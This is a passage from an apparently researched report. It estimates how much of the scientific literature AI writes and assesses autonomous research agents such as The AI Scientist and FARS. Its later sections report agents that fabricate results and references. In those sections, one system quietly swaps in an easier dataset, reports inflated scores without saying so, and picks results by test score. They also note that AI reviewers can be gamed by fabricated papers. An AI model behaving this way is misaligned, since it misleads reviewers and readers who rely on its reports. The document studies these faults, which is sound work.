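Output doubles in each of the first three rows, but the share that agents wrote ranges from zero to three-quarters. For arXiv, the 39% above the old trend is a rough estimate of the share of papers that exist because of AI, on the generous assumption that nothing else changed. The share that agents wrote could be higher or lower.

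Authors' statements show that AI use can spread much faster than output grows. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* reports that the share of arXiv mathematics preprints acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, but only 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. In biology, 17% of preprints acknowledge using an LLM, according to Abrishami's *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*, yet openRxiv has seen no deluge of preprints.

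## How much of the literature is machine-written

LLMs use certain words and phrases unusually often, so researchers can estimate how much of the text in scientific papers came from a model. Some compare word frequencies across thousands of papers, which gives a share for the whole collection without identifying any single paper. Others run each paper through a detector, a program trained to tell machine prose from human prose. Two studies of biomedical papers published in 2025 measured different things. A detector study found machine-written passages in 12% of papers, while a word-frequency study found signs of an LLM in 77%.

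### Counting words that appear too often

Epidemiologists estimate the toll of a pandemic by comparing the number of deaths with the number they would have expected from earlier years. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, did the same with words in 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. For each word, they calculated the fraction of abstracts that contained it, extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to 2024, and took the difference:

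excess = observed frequency − expected frequency

The word "delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected in 2024, and the share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. New topics can also make words more common, as the pandemic did with "coronavirus" and "lockdown". But almost all the excess words of 2024 were stylistic, such as "crucial" and "notably", which fit any subject.

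Counting a group of words gives a higher estimate than counting a single word. Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts with at least one of 291 rare words and found an excess of 13.6%. They got 13.4% with a separate group of ten common words, averaged the two figures, and concluded that LLMs had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts.

An invented example shows why this is a minimum. Suppose 30% of abstracts contained a word from the group in 2021 and 31% in 2022, so the trend predicts 33% for 2024. If the observed figure is 43%, the excess is 10 points, and LLMs processed at least 10% of the abstracts. But the true share could be 20%. If 83% of LLM-processed abstracts contain one of the words, the overall figure would still be 43% (0.2 × 83% + 0.8 × 33%). The excess would then miss half of the LLM-processed abstracts, because some would have contained such a word anyway and others contain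 none of the words.

### Fitting a blend of human and machine text

If researchers knew how often the words appear in machine text, they could calculate the share directly. Let α be the share of the collection that an LLM wrote or modified. Then

observed = (1 − α) × human + α × machine

which rearranges to

α = (observed − human) / (machine − human)

In the example, α is (43 − 33) / (83 − 33), or 20%, which is the true share.

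*Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied a fuller version of this method to 1.1 million papers from January 2020 to September 2024. The researchers took human text from before ChatGPT and had an LLM outline each paragraph, then write a new paragraph from the outline, which produced machine text with nearly the same content. They counted how often each word appeared in the sentences of each set, then found the α that made the sentences in later papers most probable.

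LLMs had rewritten an estimated 22.5% of the sentences in computer science abstracts on arXiv in September 2024. That could mean two sentences in every nine-sentence abstract, or all the sentences in fewer than a quarter of the abstracts. The estimate was 7.7% for mathematics and 8.9% for 15 journals from the publisher of *Nature*.

The method gave 2.4% for computer science in November 2022, when ChatGPT had only just been released, so a small part of the 22.5% is probably error. When Liang and colleagues had an LLM proofread human-written abstracts, the estimate rose by only about one percentage point. Their figures therefore mostly leave out authors who used an LLM just to correct grammar.

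The method's weak point is the machine text, because nobody knows which models scientists used or what they asked for. If 63% of their LLM-processed abstracts contained a marker word, rather than 83%, α in the example would be 10 / 30, or 33%. Real estimates vary just as much. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) reports that Liang's team estimated 18% for computer science abstracts in early 2024, while another team estimated 35%.

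### Nine in ten biomedical papers

Holzwarth and colleagues' August 2026 study is the source of the claim that about nine in ten recent biomedical papers involved an LLM. It covers almost 1.2 million open-access papers and avoids the need for machine text. The frequency in machine text can't be higher than 100%, so putting 100% in its place gives a new minimum:

share ≥ (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

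For example, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, compared with the 33% expected from the 2018 to 2022 trend. The excess is 17 points. Dividing that by the 67% of abstracts expected not to contain the word gives a new minimum of 25%.

The minimum comes close to the true share if nearly every LLM-processed text contains a word from the group. Suppose people use a word from a much broader group in 70% of abstracts and LLMs in 99%, and the true share is again 20%. The observed frequency is then 75.8%. The excess is only 5.8 points, but dividing it by the 30% of human-written abstracts that lack such a word gives a minimum of 19%. Holzwarth and colleagues tried groups of different sizes, discarded those that gave unstable results, and kept the one with the highest minimum. In simulated collections with a known share of LLM-processed texts, this method's estimate was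 within two percentage points of that share.

| Text | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

The 31% for abstracts in 2024 is more than twice Kobak and colleagues' minimum for the same year, although the two samples differ.

Full papers give higher figures than abstracts because a paper counts if an LLM processed any part of it. A typical full paper in the sample has about 5,200 words, some 21 times as many as a typical abstract, which has about 250. If authors ran one in ten 250-word passages through an LLM, chosen at random, 1 − 0.9^21 of papers, or 89%, would contain at least one such passage, even though people wrote the other nine-tenths of the text.

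LLMs processed much more than a tenth of the literature. For December 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated LLM use in 68% of random 255-word passages from discussion sections and 32% of those from methods sections. If this use were spread randomly across papers, practically every paper would show some. About a tenth show none, so some authors must use LLMs throughout a paper while others avoid them.

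All these estimates assume that human writing would have stayed on its old trend. Some authors now avoid words that readers associate with ChatGPT, which lowers the estimates. In *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, Thelwall (2026) tracked 80 such terms in 1.25 million articles and found that some became less common between 2024 and 2025 while others kept spreading. Newer models may also overuse different words, which a list based on 2024 abstracts would miss.

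People may also pick up words common in LLM text from reading it, which would raise the estimates. To compare countries, Holzwarth and colleagues used a fixed list of 251 words. At least one of them appeared in 83% of full papers in 2022 and 95% in 2025, which gave an LLM share of 68%. If human habits had changed so much that 90% of papers written without LLMs contained a listed word, the share would fall to 0.05 / 0.10, or 50%. Surveys in which researchers report their own use give broadly similar figures, so a much larger error is unlikely.

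LLM assistance is also common outside biomedicine. *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (telescoper, 2026), a blog post by a journal editor, describes a September study that used excess vocabulary to detect LLM assistance and found it in more than half of recent astronomy papers. According to the study, the word frequencies expected without LLMs "stopped being observable in November 2022", so any such percentage depends on a model of how people would have written.

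### Detectors

A detector scores each text. Pangram, a detector that several studies use, is a neural network trained on examples of human and machine writing. It divides a paper into windows of a few hundred words and scores each one separately, so it can find a machine-written passage in an otherwise human-written paper.

In *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature*, Richard She ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 5,077 papers that 13 biomedical journals published in 2025, excluding the methods sections. Pangram flagged at least one passage as AI-generated in 12.4% of them, and almost none in papers from 2022 to 2024.

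The gap between this 12.4% and Holzwarth and colleagues' 77% for the same year remains when one compares papers from the same country.

| Country | Papers with a flagged passage (She) | Papers with signs of an LLM (Holzwarth and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 32% | 85% |
| China | 26% | 82% |
| United States | 7.4% | 39% |

Part of the gap comes from the choice of journals. She's list includes *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, which had very few flagged papers. Most of the rest is probably due to the difference between editing and drafting. Changing a few words per page is enough to shift word frequencies across a million papers, but Pangram flags a passage only if the whole window of text it checks reads like machine text. If this explanation is right, LLMs edited most of these papers but drafted long passages in far fewer.

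A detector's errors matter most when few papers are machine-written. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers are machine-written, and the detector catches 85 of them. If it also flags 0.4% of the 900 human papers, it adds about four false alarms, and nearly every flagged paper is machine-written. If it flags 5% instead, it adds 45, and about a third of the 130 flagged papers are human-written.

False alarms would be especially unfair if they fell mainly on people writing in a second language. Liang and colleagues cite earlier research in which detectors mistook language learners' prose for machine text. Pangram seems much better, since it flagged none of 1,000 papers from 2021 in Richard She's test, which makes a false alarm rate above about 0.3% unlikely. Even at that rate, only about 15 of the roughly 630 flagged papers from 2025 would be mistakes. False alarms therefore can't explain the high figures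 for South Korea and China, where many authors probably use LLMs to write in English. Word-frequency estimates mostly avoid the problem because they compare papers with earlier ones, which also included work by second-language writers. A change in the mix of authors could still distort these estimates.

Detectors miss some machine text, particularly from new models. In one test, several models rewrote sections of ten human papers. The detector Pangram recognised every section from models it had been trained to detect, but fully flagged only seven of ten abstracts by GPT-5.1, which had just come out. Detectors therefore need regular updates to work on current papers. Some authors also run their text through "humanizer" software designed to fool detectors.

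A company that sells a detector, unslop (2026), reports a higher figure for arXiv than She does. It scored the full text of 12,750 papers and flagged about a third of the new ones, at a threshold that flags 0.4% of papers from before ChatGPT. The company says its detector catches 85% of machine-written academic text. Correcting for both kinds of error with the mixture formula gives (0.33 − 0.004) / (0.85 − 0.004), or about 39%. The company has an interest in a high number, but it sensibly used only first versions, because a revised paper could contain newer text than its date suggests.

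Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, used two detectors to examine arXiv's decision to stop accepting unpublished review papers in computer science, which arXiv had blamed on LLM-generated text. Such text was more common among reviews, but there were almost six times as many LLM-generated non-review papers as LLM-generated reviews, because researchers post far more non-review papers.

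### Submitted and published papers

Most of these studies cover papers that journals had accepted or authors had posted themselves. Journal submissions may contain more machine text. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), by the editors of the leading management journal *Organization Science*, reports Pangram scores for the abstract of every submission since 2021. The editors treat a score below 15% as little or no AI writing and one above 70% as mainly AI-generated text. By February 2026, most submissions scored above 15%.

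The editors also compared what happened to manuscripts submitted after ChatGPT's release.

| AI score of abstract | Manuscripts | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Manuscripts in the top band for AI writing made up 10% of submissions but 3% of invitations to revise. In the formula for the AI share of published papers, this corresponds to a success rate about a quarter that of manuscripts with little AI writing, rather than the tenth assumed in the hypothetical example.

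Manuscripts with more AI writing may have fared worse with editors because authors who rely heavily on AI submit weaker research, not because of the AI writing itself. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared manuscripts by the same author, those with more AI writing did not fare significantly worse. The gap could shrink if stronger researchers began to let AI write their papers.

The editors acknowledge that Pangram can't detect the use of AI for background research or analysis code, and that an abstract's score is an unreliable guide to an individual manuscript. In a sample of 230 manuscripts, some had little AI writing in the abstract and a lot in the body, and others had the reverse.

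### References to papers that do not exist

LLMs sometimes invent references, and an author who checks the text should notice. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues searched for invented references in papers indexed in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They found them in one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). That is roughly ten times the 2023 rate of one in 2,828, and the rate in 2025 was one in 458.

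Even in the latest data, under 0.4% of papers contain false references. This rate is a poor estimate of how many papers AI drafted, because a careful author removes false references and an agent with a search tool can check its own, so the rate could fall while AI writes more papers.

### What authors disclose

*Quanta Magazine*'s *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* reported that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions by late November 2026. That is about twice the share Abrishami counted in August.

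De Bie read all the new preprints in two areas of mathematics, classical analysis and representation theory, during one week in September. Of the 152 papers, 53 had statements from their authors that they had used AI for the mathematics, eight had statements that they had used it only for things like language or figures, and six had statements that they had not used it. The other 85 had no statement about AI use. If the statements were true, between 40% and 96% of the papers involved AI, depending on how many of those 85 did.

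De Bie thinks the 35% who reported mathematical use probably understate it. Authors in other fields have disclosed far less. Liang and colleagues checked 200 computer science papers from February 2024 and found two that disclosed using an LLM. Their team estimated that LLMs had modified 18% of the sentences in computer science abstracts at the time. According to telescoper, even authors who declare LLM use tend to understate how much they used. Richard She attributes the silence to stigma, since authors may fear readers will think less of their work.

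Disclosure can also rise without any change in AI use. De Bie wrote to all 152 papers' authors, asking those without a statement to add one, and several promised to do so. Such requests and new journal rules probably caused part of the increase between April and November. Forecasting AI use from the trend in disclosure is therefore risky.

### Which degrees of involvement the methods can detect

None of the methods measures directly who did the research.

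| Method | What it detects | Which degrees it can tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Excess vocabulary | Any LLM wording, including light edits | None: it gives one total for AI-edited papers and above |
| Mixture estimation | Sentences that an LLM wrote or substantially changed | None, though it mostly leaves out proofreading |
| Detectors | Passages that read as machine-written | Light editing from heavy rewriting or drafting |
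| Fabricated references | Citations that nobody checked | None |
| Disclosure | Whatever the authors report | All four, if the authors describe every step |

The text-based methods can miss AI's most important contributions. If a mathematician gets a proof from a model and writes it up without AI, the paper is AI-assisted but contains no machine-written text. The methods can just as easily overstate AI's role. A biologist may do three years of experiments, draft the paper in Korean and have an LLM translate it into English. A detector could flag every page, even though the paper is only AI-edited.

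None of these methods can identify an autonomous paper from its text, because it would look the same to a detector as a PaperOrchestra manuscript based on a person's own research.

Papers that are machine-written throughout are still the most likely to contain AI-executed or autonomous work. Six papers in She's sample, or 0.12%, appeared to be entirely AI-generated, and none disclosed it. These papers may report experiments that people carried out. But even if AI had executed the work in all six, and the detector had missed nine such papers for each one it found, the share would be about 1%. That estimate applies to papers published in well-known biomedical journals in 2025, and their authors had probably done most of the research before agents could carry out a whole analysis.

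## Whole papers by AI in machine learning research

Several teams have built systems that turn a broad topic into a finished manuscript. The teams know what their software did, so nobody has to infer AI's role from a paper's wording. Most of these systems do machine learning research. An experiment in that field usually involves training a model on one set of examples and testing it on another, which an agent can do entirely on a computer.

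### From a topic to a manuscript

The AI Scientist, which Yamada and colleagues describe in *Nature*, works in four phases. Once a person has named a subfield, an LLM proposes ideas within it, each with a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. The system then searches Semantic Scholar for similar work and discards ideas that are too close to an existing paper. This check sometimes misses earlier work on the same idea.

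In the second phase, the system runs experiments. The first version modified code that people supplied, while the later version writes its own and tries several variants at once. If a script crashes, the system records the error and may try to fix it. If the script runs, the system plots the results and a second model checks the plots for faults, such as missing labels. An LLM then picks the most promising attempt as the starting point for the next stage. The stages, in order, are a simple working version, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove one component at a time to find out which ones matter.

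In the third phase, the system writes the paper from its notes and plots, searching for references in up to 20 rounds. An automated reviewer then writes five separate reviews of the manuscript and combines them into a decision to accept or reject it.

FARS, from the company Analemma, follows a similar order but gives each stage its own agents, which share a set of files. A planning agent first breaks the study into small tasks. Tang and colleagues added this step because agents that receive a whole study tend to rush it or declare it finished after a shallow attempt. Before any drafting, another agent works out which claims the results can support. If an experiment fails to confirm the hypothesis, FARS can write it up as a negative result.

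### The workshop paper

With the organisers' consent, Yamada and colleagues submitted three of The AI Scientist's manuscripts to I Can't Believe It's Not Better, an ICLR 2025 workshop that welcomes negative results. The workshop reviewed 43 papers and accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. Reviewers knew that some papers came from an AI system, but not which ones.

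One of the three manuscripts received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The other two did not meet the threshold. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted the first, but the team withdrew it. They had decided in advance to withdraw all three because the field had no agreed rules for AI-written papers.

One acceptance in three submissions is weak evidence of how the system compares with the workshop's usual authors. If every submission had an independent 70% chance of acceptance, a set of three would have at most one accepted about 22% of the time. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist, told Scientific American that a mediocre graduate student could match that record.

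People also did a lot of selecting. According to Yamada and colleagues, two of the papers came from a pool of 25 ideas and the third from a pool of 136. For each paper, the team chose one idea, then one of several experimental runs (30 in all) and one of several write-ups (37 in all). They checked whether the idea suited the workshop, the code did what the idea required, and the formatting was correct, but they edited nothing. They correctly point out that the system would have produced the same three papers without this filtering, along with many worse ones and at a higher total cost, but somebody would still have had to find the good ones. Since people picked the ideas, the accepted paper counts as AI-executed under the lower-degree rule.

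The paper tested whether a neural network would handle new arithmetic expressions better if training penalised it for sharp changes in its internal representation from one symbol to the next. The penalty did not help and sometimes did harm. The team later examined the code and found that about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data, so the network could have scored well on them from memory. The paper also credited the type of network it used to the wrong researchers, and it was unclear about which internal quantity the penalty applied to, which one workshop reviewer's summary gets wrong. The reviewers mainly criticised the idea's motivation and the narrow range of experiments, not the overlapping data.

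Another system, Zochi, had a paper accepted at a stricter venue, the main proceedings of the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. But people steered Zochi's experiments and made the figures by hand, so the paper is weaker evidence about what an agent can do alone.

### FARS and its expert reviewers

FARS offers a much larger sample with almost no selection. Tang and colleagues gave it nine starting topics, such as memory in AI agents, and let it explore beyond them. Of its 166 papers, 72 stayed within those topics and 94 went elsewhere, and together they covered 67 narrower topics. No person chose the hypotheses or which results to publish, so the papers count as autonomous work.

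The company recruited reviewers through an open call, which drew 583 applications. It selected 88 people, all with reviewing experience, and 55 of them returned 282 valid reviews of 140 papers. They used ICLR's rating scale, with instructions not to mark a paper down for being short.

| Overall rating | Share of reviews |
|---|---|
| 0 (strong reject) | 8.2% |
| 2 | 42.9% |
| 4 | 31.2% |
| 6 (acceptance threshold) | 17.7% |
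| 8 or 10 | 0% |

Only two of the 95 papers with more than one reviewer averaged 6. No reviewer gave a score above 6, so a paper could reach that average only if every reviewer gave it a 6, which becomes less likely with each extra reviewer. 31% of the papers received at least a 4 from every reviewer, and some of these might be accepted at a less selective venue.

Reviewers found more fault with the research than with the writing. On a four-point scale, they gave presentation an average of 2.46, soundness 2.15 and contribution 2.00. Of these scores, contribution correlated most strongly with the overall rating. About 93% of reviews criticised the experiments, most often for using too few datasets or for producing findings that might not hold in other settings. FARS writes short papers by design, but many had too little evidence even for a short paper.

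Reviewers could inspect the code, logs and raw results behind each manuscript, and they reported integrity problems in 39 of the 140 papers. These included fabricated results, references to nonexistent papers, and methods that were missing from the code. Reviewers reported such problems in 43.5% of the reviews that gave a rating of 0 and in 2.0% of those that gave a 6. A reviewer who finds a fabrication will give a low rating, so the difference does not prove that the higher-rated papers were free of them.

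Unlike a conference committee, the panel was made up mostly of doctoral students, and its members chose which papers to review and knew that AI had written them. Reviewers reported using an LLM in about three-quarters of the reviews, mostly to polish or summarise text. Huxiu's *AI让科研变成“科学自动机”，副作用是什么？* (2026) reports a more favourable informal opinion from a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who thought that FARS's papers would take the bottom three places in a ranking of six papers at the level of the university's average doctoral student.

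### What one paper costs

The published costs cover different expenses. Yamada and colleagues report a cost of about $10 to $15 per paper for the first version of The AI Scientist. Using DeepSeek Coder, a cheap model, the system produced 28 papers on one topic for about $10 in total, or 36 cents each. These figures almost certainly exclude the cost of the computers that ran the experiments, since a batch also occupied eight high-end graphics processors for about 12 hours.

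Clune's estimate of $140 is for the later version, which produced its paper within 15 hours, according to Scientific American. If each of the 30 experimental runs behind the three submissions cost that much, the workshop paper cost about $4,200, not counting the researchers' time.

FARS cost $1,120 per paper, including processors and language models. It produced 166 papers in 417 hours, an average of one every two and a half hours, but it worked on many projects at once, so a single study could take much longer.

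The cost of a good paper depends heavily on the standard used. If every paper that averaged 6 counts as good, the cost is about $9,800 each. If the true success rate is two in 95, as among papers with several reviewers, the cost rises to about $53,000. That may still be less than a university spends on a student's first conference paper, but it is far more than $140.

### Expert and automated judgement

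Tang and colleagues also ran the papers through the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a program that reads a manuscript, looks up related work and gives a score. Its scores were much higher than the experts' on average. Huxiu reports the program's score for the first 100 papers alongside figures for ICLR 2026, where people wrote the papers.

| Papers | Who scored them | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| FARS, 140 papers | Experts | 3.23 |
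| FARS, 165 papers | Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 5.00 |
| FARS, first 100 papers | Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 5.05 |
| ICLR 2026, all submissions | Not stated | 4.21 |
| ICLR 2026, accepted papers | Not stated | 5.39 |

These scores are comparable only if the same program scored the human papers. If it did, FARS seems to beat the average human submission and come close to the average accepted paper. If the conference's own reviewers scored them, the average submission's 4.21 should be compared with the 3.23 that experts gave FARS, which is about a point lower.

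The program's average score was higher than the experts', but it gave only 1.8% of FARS's papers a 6 or above, compared with the experts' 11.4%. It seems to have scored most papers a little below 6, while the experts thought many were very poor and a few were acceptable.

The program's developers report in *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)* that the correlation between its scores for ICLR 2025 papers and a human reviewer's was 0.42, compared with 0.41 between two human reviewers. These results are compatible with the gap on FARS's papers, because correlation measures whether two judges rank papers in a similar order, and adding two points to all of one judge's scores wouldn't change it. The experts may also have been harsher because they could check the code, or because they knew they were reading AI's work.

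The AI Scientist's own reviewer errs towards acceptance too. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accepted and rejected papers, was 66% on papers from 2025, the same as for human committees in a 2021 experiment where two committees judged the same submissions. But Yamada and colleagues report that it accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, compared with a human figure of 17%. At these error rates, if only 10 papers in a batch of 100 deserved acceptance, the reviewer would accept about eight of them and 47 of the other 90, so most of the papers it accepted from such a weak batch would be bad. It could still help to compare two versions of a system.

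### Faults that readers can't see

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two systems for four kinds of bad practice. The systems were Agent Laboratory, which can work with or without human feedback, and the later version of The AI Scientist. The researchers invented a task, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that it could not have been in the models' training data.

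| Fault | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy datasets | No, but in 82% of runs it took the first four on the list | Yes: 47% of choices were from the easiest fifth when it saw earlier scores, 18% when it did not |
| Training on the test data | None found, but it changed the data in 2 of 20 runs | None found, but it changed the data in 5 of 20 runs |
| Reporting only the flattering measure | No sign, but the order of the instructions affected its choice | No sign, but it sometimes reported neither of the requested measures |
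| Choosing results by their test scores | Yes | Yes |

Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels to check for training on the test data. Even a perfect method should then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score means something has gone wrong. The AI Scientist reported 100% in three runs. It had replaced the dataset with an easier one of its own or used only part of it, rather than training on the test data. The resulting papers did not always mention this, and neither did the two papers from Agent Laboratory.

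To test for the last fault, Luo and colleagues started with five finished experiments whose ranking was the same on every measure. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the worst experiment had the best test score. A sound system would have kept choosing the experiment that did best on the validation data, which is set aside for making such choices. The AI Scientist chose that experiment in 82% of trials before the reversal and 32% after it, while its choice of the worst experiment rose from zero to 49%. Agent Laboratory chose the best experiment in 79% of trials before the reversal and 44% after it.

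Choosing a method by its test score inflates the reported result, even if nobody intends it. Suppose a system tries 20 methods that all have a true accuracy of 70%, and chance moves each test score by about two points. The best of the 20 will typically score about 74%. A paper that reports only that method describes an improvement that doesn't exist, even if everything else in the paper is true.

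Luo and colleagues then tested whether an LLM could detect each of the four faults in a set of projects, half of which had that fault. Given only the paper, it was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time, but it also wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) gives later accuracy figures of 54% and 82%. The researchers had planted some of the faults, and a human specialist might do better than the LLM they used. However, the workshop paper's overlapping data was found in the code.

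Some of these checks could become routine. *Beyond the Text* (2026) presents a program that extracts the claims in a manuscript, compares them with the code and then runs the code. It checks, for example, whether a paper names a well-known dataset when the code invents data or uses a small subset, the problem Luo and colleagues had found.

### Systems from the second half of 2026

FARS began its public run in February 2026, so newer systems can use better models. *ScientistTwo* (2026), from September, reports that its papers scored higher than the average accepted paper at ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025. Two automated reviewers, one of them Stanford's, scored both sets of papers, which removes the ambiguity in the FARS comparison. The result is an advance on that measure, but experts might not agree, since their assessments of FARS differed widely from the software's.

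AI reviewers are also easy to mislead. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* describes an experiment in which they accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers written to deceive them. A system that revises its manuscripts until an AI reviewer approves them could learn to exploit the same weaknesses, even if no one told it to.

Ravideshik and Kejriwal (*Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, 2026) gave 15 of FARS's research proposals to four older systems and had LLMs score the results alongside FARS's own papers. Gemini and Claude rated FARS more than twice as highly as the next best system. GPT-5.4 agreed with them only weakly, so the size of a lead depends on which model judges it. FARS also had an advantage because the proposals were its own.

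*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) addresses the problem of selection by reporting all five consecutive runs of an AI agent. The researchers had registered four of the runs in advance, so they could not leave out failures unnoticed. A person gave the agent only a general area in a sentence or two (social problems that open data could illuminate), and the agent wrote several questions and chose one. Five papers is a small sample, and AI systems did the external evaluation, but if others adopted the design, readers could see how often such systems succeed.

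*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) had a clearer success with human reviewers when the main programme of ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, accepted a paper that the system's developers had produced with it. The developers had first checked the manuscript thoroughly and edited it, and they describe the system as a tool, so the paper is best counted as AI-assisted.

The expert scores for FARS probably understate what the best systems can now do, given results like ScientistTwo's. They are still the best estimate of how people who can check the work rate a large, unselected set of papers AI produced autonomously.

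### What should carry over to other fields

The mechanical parts of the pipeline, such as finding references, fixing broken scripts and laying out manuscripts, should transfer to any field where the data are online and the analysis is code. The faults should transfer too. A system that keeps whichever machine learning result scores best could just as easily keep whichever regression is statistically significant. This might be harder to catch in fields without standard datasets, where there is no obvious benchmark to compare a suspicious result with.

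The costs probably would not hold in other fields, because they are for experiments run entirely on computers. FARS covered only part of machine learning, since it rejected any idea that needed people to label data or that exceeded a fixed computing budget. The automated scores are an equally poor guide in other fields. The Stanford reviewer searches arXiv for earlier work, and its developers expect it to be less accurate in fields that publish little there.

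Physics research can need an extra check even when the experiments run on a computer. In *Counterexample-driven autonomous research with application to excess radiated energy in a Z-pinch*, Zhu and Wu (2026) had agents simulate a plasma that a strong electric current crushes inwards. Such plasmas often radiate more energy than the motion of the collapse can supply. The agents tested a human conjecture that one process, magnetic reconnection, provides at most 10% of the excess. A surprising result in a simulation may come from the physics or from a grid that is too coarse, so one group of agents has to approve the numerical method before another may judge the claim.

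After 136 hours of work with human guidance, total heating from electrical resistance came to 12.7% of the excess. Zhu and Wu left the conjecture unresolved rather than refuted, because the figure combined reconnection with other sources of heat. A pipeline that only had to beat a number would probably have reported a result. Zhu and Wu conclude that people should keep deciding which questions are worth pursuing and what evidence would settle them. The FARS reviews give that view some support, since its papers scored lowest on contribution, but they come from a single system and from models that developers have since improved.

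## Whole papers by AI in the social sciences

An agent can carry out many studies in quantitative social science entirely on a computer, as it can in machine learning. Election returns, census tables and many other government records are online, and researchers analyse them in code, usually with one of a few standard methods. A common one is difference-in-differences. The invented sleep study used it, subtracting the change in schools that kept their timetable from the change in schools that moved it.

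In *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice* (2026), the political scientist Tom Pepinsky wrote that Claude Code "seems like a game-changer for social scientists". He had spent more than a year testing AI tools, mostly to find out what they could not do.

### One finding, four theories

Finance researchers produced the first large batch of machine-written social science papers. Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025), in *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, looked for signals that predict which stocks will do well. Each signal is a number calculated from a company's accounts, such as the change in one item divided by another. They started with every combination their method could form and discarded those that failed a series of tests.

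| Stage | Signals left |
|---|---|
| All candidates | 31,460 |
| After removing duplicates and signals with too few stocks or too short a history | 17,074 |
| Significant when stocks are sorted into ten groups | 7,102 |
| Also significant with five groups | 1,249 |
| Also significant with groups based on New York Stock Exchange firms and more weight on large firms | 640 |
| Also significant after adjusting for six known sources of return | 183 |
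| Also strong in comparison with similar published signals | 96 |

If none of the 17,074 signals had any predictive power, about 850 would still have passed the first test at the usual 5% threshold. The later tests remove many of these lucky results, but they all use the same historical returns, so some could still pass.

One LLM then named each signal, and another wrote three papers about each, for a total of 288. The final version, *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (2026), appeared in the *Journal of Economic Literature* with 95 signals and four papers about each, for a total of 380. Writing them took the model roughly 12 hours, according to Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work*.

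The four papers on a signal report the same result but explain it differently. Novy-Marx and Velikov had the model base one explanation on information spreading slowly among investors, another on firms' production decisions, and a third on households' consumption. For the fourth, the model could choose any theory. Each paper presents its theory in the introduction, as if the researcher had thought of it before seeing the results.

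An LLM wrote most of the prose, but ordinary human-written software did all the statistics, so the papers count only as AI-assisted under the lower-degree rule. The experiment therefore shows how easily AI can turn a finding into several papers, but not whether it can produce the finding.

### Why the order of theory and result matters

HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", means inventing a theory after seeing the result and presenting it as a prediction. This makes the theory look better supported than it is.

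Suppose a theory has a 20% chance of being right, and it predicts that companies with a high value of some signal will earn higher returns. If the theory is right, there is a 90% chance that the data will show this pattern. If it is wrong, there is still a 30% chance that they will, for other reasons. When a researcher states the theory and then finds the pattern, the theory's chance of being right rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or about 43%. An LLM that already has the result in its prompt will write a theory that fits, whether or not the theory is right. The fit is then no evidence for the theory, and its chance of being right stays at 20%. A reader with only the finished papers could not tell the two cases apart.

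Novy-Marx and Velikov think theorising after the fact can be legitimate, and point out that Isaac Newton supposedly saw the apple fall before he had a theory of gravity. But Newton's theory explained the tides and the motion of the planets as well as the apple. A theory about a stock signal could likewise earn support by predicting something new that later data confirm, but the 380 papers do not attempt this.

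Human researchers did not set a high standard either. Novy-Marx and Velikov cite research by Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, who found that only about half of a published signal's predictive power lasts beyond the original data. Signals mined from data without any theory did about as well. Novy-Marx and Velikov add that reviewers often insist on an "economic story", which encourages HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known). If so, requiring a theory was already a weak filter before LLMs could write one, and it is weaker now.

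The experiment also shows a weakness in measuring AI's share by citations. Each of the original 288 papers cites Novy-Marx at least three times and Velikov at least four. If Google Scholar had counted each one as a separate paper, Novy-Marx would have gained at least 864 citations and Velikov at least 1,152.

### Project APE

In Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation), the agents also choose the question and do the analysis. David Yanagizawa-Drott of the Social Catalyst Lab at the University of Zurich launched the project in early 2026 because researchers never rigorously evaluate most government policies.

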